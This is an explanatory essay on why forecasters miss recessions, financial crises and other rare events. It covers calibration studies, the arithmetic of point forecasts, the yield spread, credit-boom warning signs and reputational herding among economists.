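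Disease specialists have a mixed record. Most published forecasts of Ebola deaths were too high, and early forecasts of US swine flu cases in 2009 were far too low. In 2020 Tetlock said experts had warned well about the basic danger of COVID-19, but suggested that they adapted less nimbly than superforecasters as the pandemic developed (Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*).

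The Ukraine forecast was much better. On Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* page, staff write that users rated an invasion more likely than many commentators did, and from mid-January thought it more likely than not. Astral Codex Ten's *Ukraine Warcasting* compares several forecasting platforms and finds that Metaculus did better than the superforecasters, though differences in question wording may explain that.

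The two cases are a weaker test than a recession forecast made in April of the year before, because people wrote these questions after the warning signs had appeared. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) opened on 10 December 2021, when Ukraine estimated that more than 90,000 Russian troops were at its border and US intelligence had already reported plans for an invasion. Good Judgment Open's question gave a January count of 2,798 COVID-19 cases. Neither question shows whether anyone would have put a sensible probability on the event a year earlier, when nobody was asking about it.

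### Experts who expect too much

Political experts tend to predict too much change. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported on forecasts he had collected from several hundred of them. Many of the questions asked whether things would stay the same or shift in one of two directions, and the experts put too much probability on the shifts. An economist who forecasts growth every year makes the opposite mistake, because growth is the normal state of an economy.

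The largest study of security officials also finds too many false alarms, but it finds misses too. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports on over 60,000 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most of the questions concerned facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some concerned the future. Statements that the officials rated 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and those they rated 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. The second error is the same kind as a missed recession, because the officials dismissed things that turned out to be true.

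An experiment by Friedman also showed the bias towards false alarms. Friedman asked half the officials how likely it was that, for example, ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half the reverse. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110 percent, and for 244 of them the total was above 100. The officials were too ready to believe whichever statement they were given.

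However, a false positive in this study is any false statement that people believed, whether the news was good or bad. Officials who overestimated the chance of a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the end of 2022, for example, committed a false positive by expecting peace. So the study does not show that security officials expect too many disasters. The bias was stronger in the forecasts than in the factual questions, but Friedman warns that the two sets may have differed in difficulty. These were also quick survey answers. David Mandel and Alan Barnes, whom Friedman cites, checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence analysts' actual work and found the analysts underconfident.

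### Thin data and interested forecasters

The clearest evidence that a forecaster's position matters comes from the Shuttle, where different people judged the same engine, and the IMF, where the same people judged different governments. In both cases, the estimates were most reassuring where bad news would have been most awkward for the institution. But institutional pressure cannot be the whole explanation. In February 2020, the superforecasters had no hospital or ministry to protect, yet they gave a 3 percent chance to something that happened a month later. In Friedman's study, 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys as the officials were about as overconfident as they were, so the officials' jobs probably did not cause their overconfidence.

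Experts also tend to miss more often when they have little data, as the contrast between the Soyuz and Delta rockets suggests. Sparse data also makes it easier for forecasters with a stake in the outcome to skew their estimates, because a manager can dispute a base rate from other people's rockets more easily than one from a hundred flights of their own. But more data would not have prevented the IMF's miss, because its staff already had the figures on credit and borrowing and believed that a crisis in a rich country was unlikely.

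How forecasters are asked may matter as much. IMF staff and Shuttle managers were describing how a system would normally behave, so they had to raise the possibility of disaster themselves. Friedman's officials and the Metaculus users were asked for a numerical estimate about a specific event. The 110 percent result suggests that being asked this way is enough to raise estimates, which would help with events that experts otherwise leave out but add false alarms elsewhere.

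## Are the misses errors, or what good forecasting of rare events looks like?

A forecaster can miss nearly every recession while holding sensible beliefs, because a growth forecast that averages the possible outcomes tends to stay positive even when the risk of recession has risen a lot. This could explain many of the 148 misses in 153 recessions. How many it explains depends on how strong the early warnings were and whether forecasters gave them enough weight.

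### When does a growth forecast turn negative?

Suppose a forecaster expects output to fall by 2 percent if there is a recession and to grow by 2.5 percent if there isn't. The first figure is about the average for recessions in advanced economies in An and colleagues' data, and the second is a round number for an ordinary year. If the forecaster puts the probability of a recession at *p*, the average outcome is

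−2*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 − 4.5*p*.

This drops below zero only when *p* is greater than 2.5/4.5, or 56 percent.

Raising the probability of a recession from the base rate of 12 percent to 56 percent takes strong evidence. In odds, 12 percent is 12 to 88, or about 0.14, and 56 percent is 5 to 4, or 1.25. By Bayes' rule, the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is before a recession as before an ordinary year. To raise the odds from 0.14 to 1.25, the evidence has to be about nine times as likely before a recession as before an ordinary year.

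| Probability of recession | Growth forecast | How much likelier the evidence must be before a recession |
|---|---|---|
| 12% (base rate) | 2.0% | no evidence needed |
| 30% | 1.2% | 3 times |
| 45% | 0.5% | 6 times |
| 56% | 0.0% | 9 times |
| 80% | −1.1% | 29 times |

A hypothetical economist has an indicator that flashes before 60 percent of recessions and before 10 percent of other years. Over 1,000 years with 120 recessions, it flashes 160 times, 72 of them before a recession. A flash therefore means a 45 percent chance of recession, nearly four times the base rate, and the economist cuts the growth forecast from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. When the indicator doesn't flash, the chance is 6 percent and the forecast is 2.2 percent. These probabilities are correct, and the information is useful. But the forecast never falls below zero, so the economist misses all 120 recessions.

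The probability of recession at which an economist should publish a negative number depends on the assumptions. An economist who publishes the most likely outcome instead of the average needs only 50 percent, which takes evidence about seven times as likely to appear before a recession as at other times. For economists who publish the average, the threshold is about 60 percent in emerging economies, where recessions average about −3 percent and forecasts start out around 4.5 percent. The threshold is lower for a deep slump. An economist who feared a 6 percent fall should publish a negative number once the probability of that fall passed 29 percent.

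The same arithmetic produces large errors in recession years. An economist who couldn't tell which years were riskier would forecast 2 percent growth every year and be 4 points too high in every recession. In April of the year before a recession, the consensus forecast for advanced economies was 4.7 points too high. The comparison is rough because it assumes 2.5 percent growth in ordinary years, but it suggests that most of the 4.7-point error would have arisen without any bias.

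Forecasters miss booms too, as we would expect if they publish the average of possible outcomes. An and colleagues define a boom as a year in which growth was more than one standard deviation above the country's average. Forecasts for boom years start close to the usual figure and rise too little. Fear of a false recession alarm can't explain that, and An and colleagues take it as some support for the view that misses come more from a lack of information than a lack of incentives. However, the forecasts were still about 1.5 percentage points too low in December of the boom year. Averaging can't explain an error that late, so forecasters may also have been slow to revise.

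We can use the threshold to check whether forecasters were too cautious about calling recessions. If a calibrated forecaster publishes a negative number only when the probability of recession is above 56 percent, at least 56 percent of those negative forecasts should come true. Of the recession calls the consensus made in the year before, only 38 percent of those made in April and 44 percent of those made in October came true. These figures show no sign that the consensus waited for too much evidence. If anything, it was too quick to call recessions, although there were few enough calls for chance to explain the gap, and forecasters who feared a deep slump could reasonably have gone negative at a lower probability.

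### The forecaster's dilemma

After a disaster, people judge forecasters by whether they saw it coming. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that this penalizes good forecasters and rewards anyone who always predicts disaster.

The simulation compared three forecasters on 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a part that a well-informed forecaster can see, which accounted for a third of the variation, and a part that nobody can. The perfect forecaster reports the visible part, and the uninformed one always gives the long-run average of zero. The "extremist" also sees the visible part but always adds 2.5 to it, an exaggeration of 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes.

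| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Uninformed | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's forecasts are by far the worst overall but come closest in the extreme cases. The highest 5 percent of outcomes average about 2.1. Only a third of the variation is visible, so the perfect forecaster's predictions for those cases average about 0.7, which is 1.4 too low, while the extremist's average 3.2, which is 1.1 too high.

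Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Over all quarters from 1985 to mid-2011, the best of four statistical models of US growth was one whose parameters could change over time. Among only the quarters with growth below 0.1 percent, about a tenth of the total, a simpler model with fixed parameters looked best. Looking only at quarters with extreme inflation made all four models seem better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

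The problem is worst where outcomes are hard to predict. In the simulations, when the perfect forecaster could see most of what determined the outcome, the extremist scored worse than the perfect forecaster even in the extreme cases. Lerch and colleagues suggest the problem is likely to be serious in economic and earthquake forecasting. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists three years later but upheld a reduced sentence for the official.

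In the recession data, a forecaster who predicted a recession at random for one country in five each year would have caught about 31 of the 153 recessions, while the consensus in April of the year before caught 5. The random forecaster would also have raised about 230 false alarms, but a critic who looked only at recessions would miss them. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that judging forecasts this way gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because nobody checks the forecast when the predicted disaster doesn't come.

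Counts of how many recessions were predicted in advance, such as Andrew Brigden's for the IMF, have this weakness. An and colleagues partly avoid it by also reporting false alarms. A sounder method is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome and check calibration, because a forecaster who exaggerates will fail that test. Scoring rules can also put extra weight on extreme events without rewarding exaggeration, although Lerch and colleagues found that such rules rarely distinguished good forecasts from bad ones better than ordinary rules did.

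### People who made the right call

*Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that a correct prediction of an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. It supports this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and forecasts published in *The Wall Street Journal*. After 2008, however, the press gave a lot of attention to economists who had predicted the crisis and treated their predictions as proof of skill.

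Forecasters who weigh all the evidence will seldom find enough to predict an extreme event. As NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains, those who overreact to a single signal will predict extreme events often, and some of their predictions will come true. So the people who correctly predicted an extreme event will include many who overreact.

The newspaper data cover three years of experts' forecasts for interest rates and inflation. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, the experts who had a big success by going against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the longer run. One of them, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when the consensus forecast was low. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the two previous periods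 he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

The result comes from only three years of interest rate and inflation forecasts, so it may be weaker for economists who predict recessions. It also describes a tendency across a group, and doesn't show that any particular dissenter was lucky. Raghuram Rajan's 2005 warning about bank lending explained how a panic would spread, and people could have assessed that explanation at the time. Being right in 2008 makes his explanation a little more credible, but much less so than his later reputation suggests.

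### Were the stated probabilities too low?

Whether forecasters rated recessions too unlikely is a separate question, and answering it requires the probabilities they stated. The Philadelphia Fed's survey has asked forecasters for these since 1968, for the current quarter and each of the next four.

Rudebusch and Williams (2007), in *Forecasting Recessions*, compared the panel's average probabilities with what happened. They counted any quarter of falling output as a recession quarter, using the growth figure published about three months after the quarter ended. This rule gave 19 recession quarters in nearly 40 years, and 14 of them fell within officially dated US recessions.

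The panel did better at shorter horizons. For the current quarter, its probabilities rose in periods of weak or falling output. Rudebusch and Williams cite Lahiri and Wang (2006), who also found that the panel's probabilities for the current and next quarter had predictive power. That predictive power fell quickly at longer horizons, and three or four quarters ahead Rudebusch and Williams saw little sign that the panel had any useful information.

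The panel's main problem seems to be that its probabilities for a year ahead are much the same whether or not a recession is coming. That is different from the probabilities being too low on average. Nineteen quarters in nearly 40 years is about one in eight, and in its third-quarter survey of 2026 the panel gave 20 to 22 percent, well above that rate. One survey proves little about the whole record, but it doesn't suggest that the panel ignores the risk.

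The panel's growth forecasts had the same weakness. Rudebusch and Williams turned the median growth forecast into a probability of falling output by assuming that forecast errors followed a bell curve with their historical spread. The result was usually close to the probability that panellists gave directly, so someone who knew the usual size of the errors could have worked out roughly the same risk from the growth forecasts alone. But in 1979 and 1980, and for much of the 1990s, the panel stated lower probabilities than its own growth forecasts implied. The first of those periods included a recession, so panellists may sometimes have understated a risk implied by their own forecasts.

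Other surveys suggest that economists hold back from forecasting negative growth. In *The Wall Street Journal*'s February 2019 survey, described in Econbrowser's *If a Recession Shows Up in 2020, Who Will Have Predicted It?*, nobody forecast a fall in output for 2019, and only two panellists forecast one for 2020, of 0.1 percent. Yet most expected the next recession to start in 2020. Some of that gap is legitimate, since a recession that starts late in a year can leave growth for the year positive. Output did fall in 2020, because of the pandemic. Almost the whole panel missed this in their growth forecasts, although most had named the right year for the recession, for reasons unrelated to the virus.

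### The yield curve

The panel's weak record a year ahead could simply reflect how unpredictable recessions are. Rudebusch and Williams tested this by comparing the panel with a model that used a single piece of public information.

The yield curve shows how interest rates on government debt vary with the length of the loan. Investors normally earn more for lending over ten years than over three months. This difference, the yield spread, shrinks when a central bank raises short-term rates. It turns negative, or "inverts", when investors expect those rates to fall again, as they usually do in a slump. Rudebusch and Williams used a standard probit model to convert the spread into a probability of falling output. They estimated the model using only the data available at the time of each forecast.

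The panel was slightly more accurate than the model for the current quarter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model was significantly more accurate three and four quarters ahead. The panel's growth forecasts showed the same pattern, and the errors in those forecasts were strongly correlated with earlier values of the spread. Panellists could have seen the spread when they made their forecasts, so part of their error was avoidable.

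The forecasters also had plenty of time to learn to use the yield spread. Economists had been writing about it since the late 1980s, and Rudebusch and Williams deliberately used a model published in 1991. It still beat the panel at the longer horizons in most tests limited to the latest 20 years. *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions* (Croushore and Marsten, 2014) repeated the comparison with the recession of 2007 to 2009 included, and with different start dates, end dates and measures of output, and the result held up. *Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (Coe and Vahey) extended the comparison to the end of 2023 and found that the spread and a measure of financial conditions still did relatively well at the longer horizons.

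The case against relying on the spread is that its history is short and some of its signals have been doubtful. The Cleveland Fed's survey of the research, *Does the Yield Curve Predict Output?*, shows the spread falling before every US recession from 1953 to mid-2020 and inverting before most of them. But Rudebusch and Williams had only six recessions to test, between 1968 and 2007. The curve also inverted in the third quarter of 2019. The Boston Fed's *Predicting Recessions Using the Yield Curve* argues that an inversion probably overstates the risk when monetary policy is already loose, as it was then. A recession did follow within a year, but it came with the pandemic, which bond investors are unlikely to have foreseen. The curve inverted again in late 2022 and stayed that way for about two years, and no recession came.

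Economists who followed the yield curve mechanically would have joined the false recession alarm of 2022. The yield spread deserved more weight than the panel gave it before 2007, but it isn't strong enough to support confident predictions.

### Credit booms before financial crises

The strongest evidence that usable warnings existed comes from financial crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022), a study of 42 countries from 1950 to 2016, argues that such crises can be predicted. Officials who handled the 2008 crisis, including the former US Treasury secretaries Hank Paulson and Tim Geithner, have said they can't.

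"Predictable Financial Crises" examines periods when lending and asset prices had both grown fast over the previous three years. A country was in the "red zone" for business if growth in company debt, relative to national output, was in the top fifth of the whole sample and stock market growth was in the top third. The household red zone was defined the same way, using household debt and house prices. In normal times, when neither lending nor asset prices were growing unusually fast, the chance of a crisis starting within three years was about 7 percent. In the red zone it was about 40 percent.

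| Warning sign | Country-years with the sign | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises that had the sign in the three years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business red zone | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household red zone | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either red zone | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |
| Looser "yellow zone", either kind | 515 | 20% | 41 of 50 |

Conditions abroad mattered too. Germany was far from the red zone in 2007, but about a third of the other countries were in it. Taking this into account, Greenwood and colleagues estimated a 37 percent risk that Germany would have a crisis within three years, and it had one in 2008. The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006, and its estimated risk rose from 31 percent to 51 percent over those years.

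Greenwood and colleagues set the cutoffs using data from the whole period, including 2008, so their results could reflect hindsight. When they based each year's cutoffs only on earlier data, being in the business red zone raised the three-year risk by 34 points instead of 38, and being in the household red zone raised it by 24 instead of 30. When they dropped everything after 2000, the business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger. Recalculating the cutoffs from the pre-2000 data as well weakened the results somewhat. A careful analyst in 2005 could therefore have found much of this signal, though with less confidence than the whole-period figures suggest.

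There are also fewer independent cases than there seem to be, because red zones come in runs of several years and one crisis can make several of those years count as correct warnings. Sweden was in the business red zone in 1987, 1988 and 1989 and had a crisis in 1991, so 1987 counts as a false alarm and the next two years as correct warnings. In the United States, 2002 and 2003 count as false alarms even though a crisis came in 2007. An economist who began warning in 2002 would have had to keep warning for five years before the crisis came.

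Misses and false alarms remain common whatever the cutoffs. More than half the business red-zone years were not followed by a crisis within three years, and 18 of the 50 crises came without either red zone. The yellow zone catches nine more crises, but four out of five of its warnings are false alarms. The business measures explain only about 8 percent of the variation in whether a crisis followed.

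Greenwood and colleagues reply that a warning doesn't have to be right most of the time to be worth acting on. Economic growth was close to normal after the false alarms, which suggests acting on them may not cost much. In one of their examples, early action makes a coming crisis 30 percent less severe, and costs 2 percent of a year's output if no crisis was coming. Under those assumptions, governments should act once the risk of a crisis within three years passes 31 percent. But the costs of acting are assumed, and Greenwood and colleagues acknowledge that good estimates don't exist.

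This evidence fits the arithmetic of growth forecasts well. About 12 percent of all country-years were followed by a crisis within three years, so a rise to 45 percent in the business red zone means that the red zone is about six times as likely before a crisis as at other times. That ratio matches the imaginary indicator described earlier and is still below nine. The risk for the next year alone was only 13 percent. If a crisis means a 2 percent fall in output, a forecaster who fully believed the signal would cut next year's growth forecast only to about 1.9 percent. The signal could justify stricter limits on bank lending, but few readers of a growth forecast would have noticed its effect.

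### Unpredictability, point forecasts and bias

Unpredictability explains most of the misses in year-ahead forecasts. The better early signals make a recession or a crisis several times more likely, but still not the most likely outcome, and an unbiased economist would have predicted positive growth a year ahead of nearly all of the 153 recessions. The risk of a crisis within three years did reach 79 percent when both red zones occurred together, but only seven crises followed that warning.

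Point forecasts make the record look worse than it is, but they probably hid few good warnings, because the Philadelphia panel's probabilities didn't do well three or four quarters ahead either. Asking economists for probabilities would show how worried they are without giving them information they lack.

Bias explains the smallest share of the year-ahead misses, but it is the part forecasters could have fixed. The clearest evidence is that the panel underused the yield spread for decades after economists had shown its value. The IMF's confidence in 2007, despite warning signs in US debt and house prices, is probably another example of bias. Correcting these mistakes would have raised many of the downturn probabilities but turned few of the growth forecasts negative.

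Bias is a more likely explanation for misses made closer to the event. By April of the recession year, forecasters had much better data, yet they missed 69 of the 153 recessions. Some of those recessions were shallow or began later in the year. For the rest, many forecasters must have had strong evidence of a downturn, and either didn't believe it or didn't publish what they believed.

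## Do herding and reputation keep forecasters from calling a downturn?

Some forecasters who missed a recession despite strong warnings may have seen it coming and kept quiet. A forecaster's mistake looks more like bad luck than incompetence when everybody else made it too, so it can be safer to publish what the others publish. Economists have worked out this argument in detail but have much less evidence that it describes real forecasters. In rich countries, the most common test suggests that forecasters exaggerate their differences instead. The signs of herding come mainly from emerging economies and crises, and even there herding is only one possible explanation.

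### Why a forecaster might copy

In Scharfstein and Stein's classic model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers who care about their reputation may copy other managers' investments and ignore what they know themselves. An example with invented numbers illustrates how the same reasoning applies to forecasts.

Ana publishes a forecast first and Ben second. Each is either skilled or unskilled, and neither knows which. Each privately sees a sign of growth or a sign of recession. A skilled forecaster's sign is right 80 percent of the time, and an unskilled forecaster's is no better than a coin toss. Two skilled forecasters always see the same sign, because they are reading the same real evidence. Clients see only the forecasts. Once the outcome is known, they judge how likely each forecaster is to be skilled, starting from a 50 percent chance.

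Suppose growth and recession are equally likely to begin with. Ana forecasts growth, and Ben sees a sign of recession. Ana's forecast and Ben's sign cancel out, so Ben puts the chance of a recession at 50 percent. If clients take both forecasts at face value, his standing will end up as follows.

| Chance, in clients' eyes, that Ben is skilled | If output grows | If output falls |
|---|---|---|
| Ben agrees with Ana and forecasts growth | 65% | 46% |
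| Ben forecasts a recession | 13% | 53% |

Ben expects his standing with clients to end up at 56 percent if he agrees with Ana and 33 percent if he dissents, so he copies her. If he is wrong alone, his standing falls from 50 percent to 13. If they are both wrong, they share the blame and his standing falls only to 46, because two skilled forecasters could have seen the same misleading sign. Being right alone also leaves him with a lower standing than being right with Ana, because clients know that two forecasters who disagree can't both be skilled.

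Clients may realise that Ben always copies Ana. They then learn nothing from his agreement, and his standing stays at 50 percent, which is still better than the 33 percent he expects from dissent. The clients lose out because they learn what Ana saw but not what Ben saw. If 28 more forecasters reason as Ben does, a consensus of 30 forecasts will contain only one person's information.

Skilled forecasters make similar mistakes in this example, and Scharfstein and Stein thought that copying required this. In a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that copying requires it only in a special case, which in the example is when growth and recession start out equally likely. If growth starts out somewhat more likely, Ben copies Ana's forecast of growth even when skilled forecasters' signs are independent.

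Recessions are much rarer than that. With a base rate of 12 percent, Ana's sign of recession should raise her estimate only to 20 percent. She would then expect a standing of 35 percent if she called a recession and 55 percent if she forecast growth, so she would forecast growth even with nobody to copy. But an economist with no career to protect would also forecast growth if asked for the more likely outcome. Reputation can change the forecast only when the evidence for a recession is already strong.

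*Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen, 2013) explains how forecasters can also shade their numbers without copying anyone. Suppose public information points to 2 percent growth, an economist's private evidence points to a 2 percent fall, and the two are equally reliable. Her best estimate is zero. If she publishes that, clients who take her forecast at face value can subtract the public part and work out that her private evidence pointed to −2. But she expects the outcome to be zero, so she would look better informed if clients thought her private evidence had pointed to zero. Publishing 1 percent would lead them to think so. Clients who understand this incentive can trust her forecast only on whether growth will be higher or lower than generally expected, not on the size of the difference.

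### How sure does a forecaster have to be?

Let *G* be what a forecaster gains from a lone correct call, compared with missing the recession along with everyone else. Let *L* be what she loses from a lone false alarm, compared with joining everyone else in a correct forecast of growth. If she puts the chance of a recession at *p*, calling it pays when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which means *p* > *L*/(*L* + *G*).

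If *L* is three times *G*, she should keep quiet until she is 75 percent sure. In Ben's table, a lone correct call gains him 53 minus 46, or 7 points, and a lone false alarm loses him 65 minus 13, or 52 points, so he would have to be about 88 percent sure.

| Loss from a lone false alarm, compared with the gain from a lone correct call | Calls a recession above | How much likelier the evidence must be before a recession, starting from 12% |
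|---|---|---|
| One third as large | 25% | 2 times |
| Equal | 50% | 7 times |
| Three times as large | 75% | 22 times |
| Seven times as large | 88% | 51 times |

Even without concern for her reputation, an economist who publishes the average of the possible outcomes will forecast negative growth only if she thinks the probability of a recession is above about 56 percent. Reputation therefore makes her less likely to forecast a downturn only if *L* is more than about 1.3 times *G*. A year ahead, it probably prevents few recession forecasts, because even good warning signs seldom raise the probability above 50 percent. It could matter much more in the spring of a recession year, when an economist might be 65 percent sure and still prefer to wait.

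Nobody seems to have measured *L* and *G* for recession calls, so the 75 percent is only an illustration. Economists have studied the related question of whether forecasters mind errors in one direction more than the other. *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements 2018) describes a model by Capistrán and Timmermann in which an economist who minds underestimating growth more than overestimating it publishes a number above the average she expects. The gap is proportional to the variance of the outcome, so she exaggerates growth most when the outlook is most uncertain. That would fit the record before recessions, but a forecast that is too high could come from fear of embarrassment or from sincere optimism, and the published number alone can't show which.

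We can't infer the threshold from the record of consensus recession calls either, because by the time an average forecast falls below zero, many panellists expect a recession and nobody who forecasts one is taking a risk alone. So although 76 percent of the calls made in April of the recession year came true, close to what a 75 percent threshold would produce, that isn't good evidence that individual forecasters use such a threshold.

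### Forecasters who want to be noticed

Some forecasters profit from standing out, although the argument so far assumes that doing so is dangerous. Laster, Bennett and Geoum point out in *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* that newspapers celebrate the most accurate forecaster of the year but have little reason to embarrass the least accurate, since they want firms to keep taking part in their surveys. For a small consultancy, *G* may therefore be larger than *L*.

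In their model, all forecasters have the same information and agree on the probability of every outcome. An employer docks a forecaster's pay for inaccuracy and pays a bonus for publicity. The publicity goes to whoever gets the outcome exactly right, and is shared if several do. If only accuracy counts, everybody publishes the average of the possible outcomes. If only publicity counts, the number of forecasters predicting each outcome is proportional to its probability.

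Suppose 50 forecasters each predict either growth or a recession, and those who are right split a prize. All 50 think a recession has a 12 percent chance. If they all predict growth, each wins one fiftieth of the prize 88 percent of the time, for an expected share of 1.8 percent. The first to switch to recession has an expected share of 12 percent. Forecasters keep switching until six predict a recession and 44 predict growth, when each has an expected share of 2 percent. The six predict a recession even though they think it is no more likely than the other 44 do.

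When accuracy and publicity both count, the number of forecasters who choose an outcome *x* is

*n*(*x*) = *P f*(*x*) / (*k* + *r x*²),

where *f*(*x*) is the probability of that outcome, *x* is its distance from the average, *P* is the value of the publicity, and *r* is the weight employers give to accuracy relative to publicity. The constant *k* makes the numbers add up to the size of the panel. Because the distance is squared, raising *r* thins out the extreme forecasts first, and recession forecasts are usually among the most extreme.

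Even a panel that cared only about publicity would not produce a consensus forecast of recession. If the six recession forecasts are for −2 percent and the 44 others for 2.5 percent, the average is 2.0 percent, the same as if everybody had reported honestly. Publicity-seeking would show up only in the range of the forecasts. If the 28 panellists who forecast US growth for 2020 in October 2019 had cared only about publicity and gone by the 12 percent base rate, about three of them would have forecast a fall in output. The lowest forecast was 1.3 percent, so the extreme version of the model fails for that month.

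A moderate version of the claim holds up better. Laster and colleagues tested it on *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a monthly newsletter that publishes forecasts with the names of the firms that made them. They took 1,197 forecasts of the following year's US growth, made by 129 firms each December from 1976 to 1995, and grouped the firms by industry before comparing them.

Forecasts from industrial companies, which use the numbers for their own planning, were on average 0.37 percentage points from the consensus. Those from independent forecasters, whose firms depend on their reputation, were 0.82 points away. Banks were close to the industrial companies, and securities firms were further out. The industry a forecaster worked in accounted for about 10 percent of the variation in these distances, but for less than 1 percent of the variation in whether forecasts were above or below the consensus.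 So the independents strayed further from the consensus in both directions, but were no more pessimistic than the others.

These differences were observed, but the explanation for them comes from the model. The independents also made the largest errors, which would happen if they were chasing publicity, but also if small firms had fewer staff and worse models. The publicity explanation is supported by the fact that the consensus was more accurate than all but one of the 38 firms with long records, with a typical error 22 percent below the average firm's. Anyone who wanted only to be accurate could have stayed close to it. But psychologists would point out that overconfident people also ignore the consensus, and we can't tell from these figures whether a forecaster was overconfident or deliberately seeking publicity.

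Career patterns among stock analysts fit the reputational explanation better. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts of company earnings if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer. The model implies that newcomers should stay close to the crowd because they have the most to lose from an early embarrassment. But an analyst with a weak record would have good reason to rely on other people's forecasts even if reputation didn't matter.

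### How to test for herding

Similar forecasts don't prove herding, since economists read the same statistics and use similar methods, but the inference is still common. In *Experts' earning forecasts*, Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' forecasts differed from one another far less than from actual earnings. For large US companies, the typical error was about ten times the typical disagreement. Guedj and Bouchaud concluded that analysts herd strongly.

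Marinovic and colleagues reject this reasoning. In their model, honest forecasters combine public information with a little private information. If the private information should get only 1 percent of the weight, their errors will be ten times as large as their disagreements even if nobody copies anyone else. One percent may not be realistic for stock analysts, but forecasts would also fall in a narrow range if nobody knew much beyond the public facts.

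Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, used share prices instead. When an analyst changed a recommendation, prices moved more if the change was away from the consensus than if it was towards it. Investors apparently treated a move towards the consensus as less informative. This is some of the better evidence for herding, though it concerns advice to buy or sell shares. Jegadeesh and Kim also found more herding at large brokerages, whereas Clement and Tse found analysts at large brokerages bolder, so even within one profession the pattern depends on what analysts are forecasting and how researchers measure herding.

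For numerical forecasts, most recent studies use a test that *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced for forecasts of company earnings. An honest forecast should be too high half the time and too low half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. Suppose that the consensus is 2 percent and an economist privately expects 1 percent. If she herds and publishes 1.5, her forecast will be too high more than half the time. If she exaggerates and publishes 0.5, it will be too low more than half the time.

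The test therefore averages two shares: the share of forecasts above the consensus that turn out too high, and the share of forecasts below the consensus that turn out too low. This average, *S*, is 0.5 for honest forecasting, lower for herding and higher for anti-herding. If 40 of 100 forecasts above the consensus are too high and 44 of 100 below it are too low, *S* is 0.42, a sign of herding.

Averaging the two shares protects the test against surprises that hit everyone. An unexpected slump makes more of the high forecasts too high and fewer of the low ones too low, and the two changes cancel. But for the same reason, the test reveals little about herding in unexpected downturns. When output falls far below every forecast, all the forecasts above the consensus are too high and none of those below it are too low. The shares are 1 and 0, so *S* is 0.5 whether the forecasters herded or not.

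### Rich countries, emerging economies and crises

*Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises* (Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz, 2012) applies this test to 226,851 growth forecasts for 45 countries, which 1,604 forecasters had submitted to Consensus Economics by the end of 2011. It compares each forecast with the previous month's consensus. For forecasts of the following year, *S* was significantly above 0.5 in 31 countries and significantly below it in five. For forecasts of the current year, *S* was significantly above 0.5 in 20 countries and significantly below it in nine.

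| Country | *S*, current-year forecasts | *S*, next-year forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Japan | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Germany | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Italy | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mexico | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Argentina | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Estonia | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Most of the countries with signs of herding were emerging economies, including Argentina, Peru, Turkey and the Baltic states. Economic crises, rather than income as such, explained the pattern. Rülke and colleagues counted the crises each country had in a year, such as banking crises, currency crashes and defaults, on a scale from 0 to 6. With no crisis, *S* averaged about 0.57, and each additional crisis lowered it by about 0.07, so two in the same year would bring it to about 0.43. Forecasts showed clear signs of herding in Russia in 1998 and 1999, and in Turkey from 1999 to 2001.

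If this is right, herding is weakest in year-ahead forecasts for stable economies, where the consensus misses almost every recession, and strongest once a country is already in trouble. Herding could help explain why forecasters are slow to accept how bad a slump is, but not why they fail to predict it. Even that partial explanation is shaky, because the effect was no longer statistically significant when Rülke and colleagues replaced the crisis score with a simple marker for recessions. They also say they cannot tell from their data what causes the herding.

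Slow revision could produce the same results. Suppose every economist in a collapsing economy cuts the forecast each month, but never by enough, and ignores what colleagues are doing. Nearly all the forecasts will be below last month's consensus and still too high. If the economists raise their forecasts just as slowly in the recovery, nearly all will be above last month's consensus and still too low. Both shares in the test will be close to zero, and *S* will appear to show strong herding.

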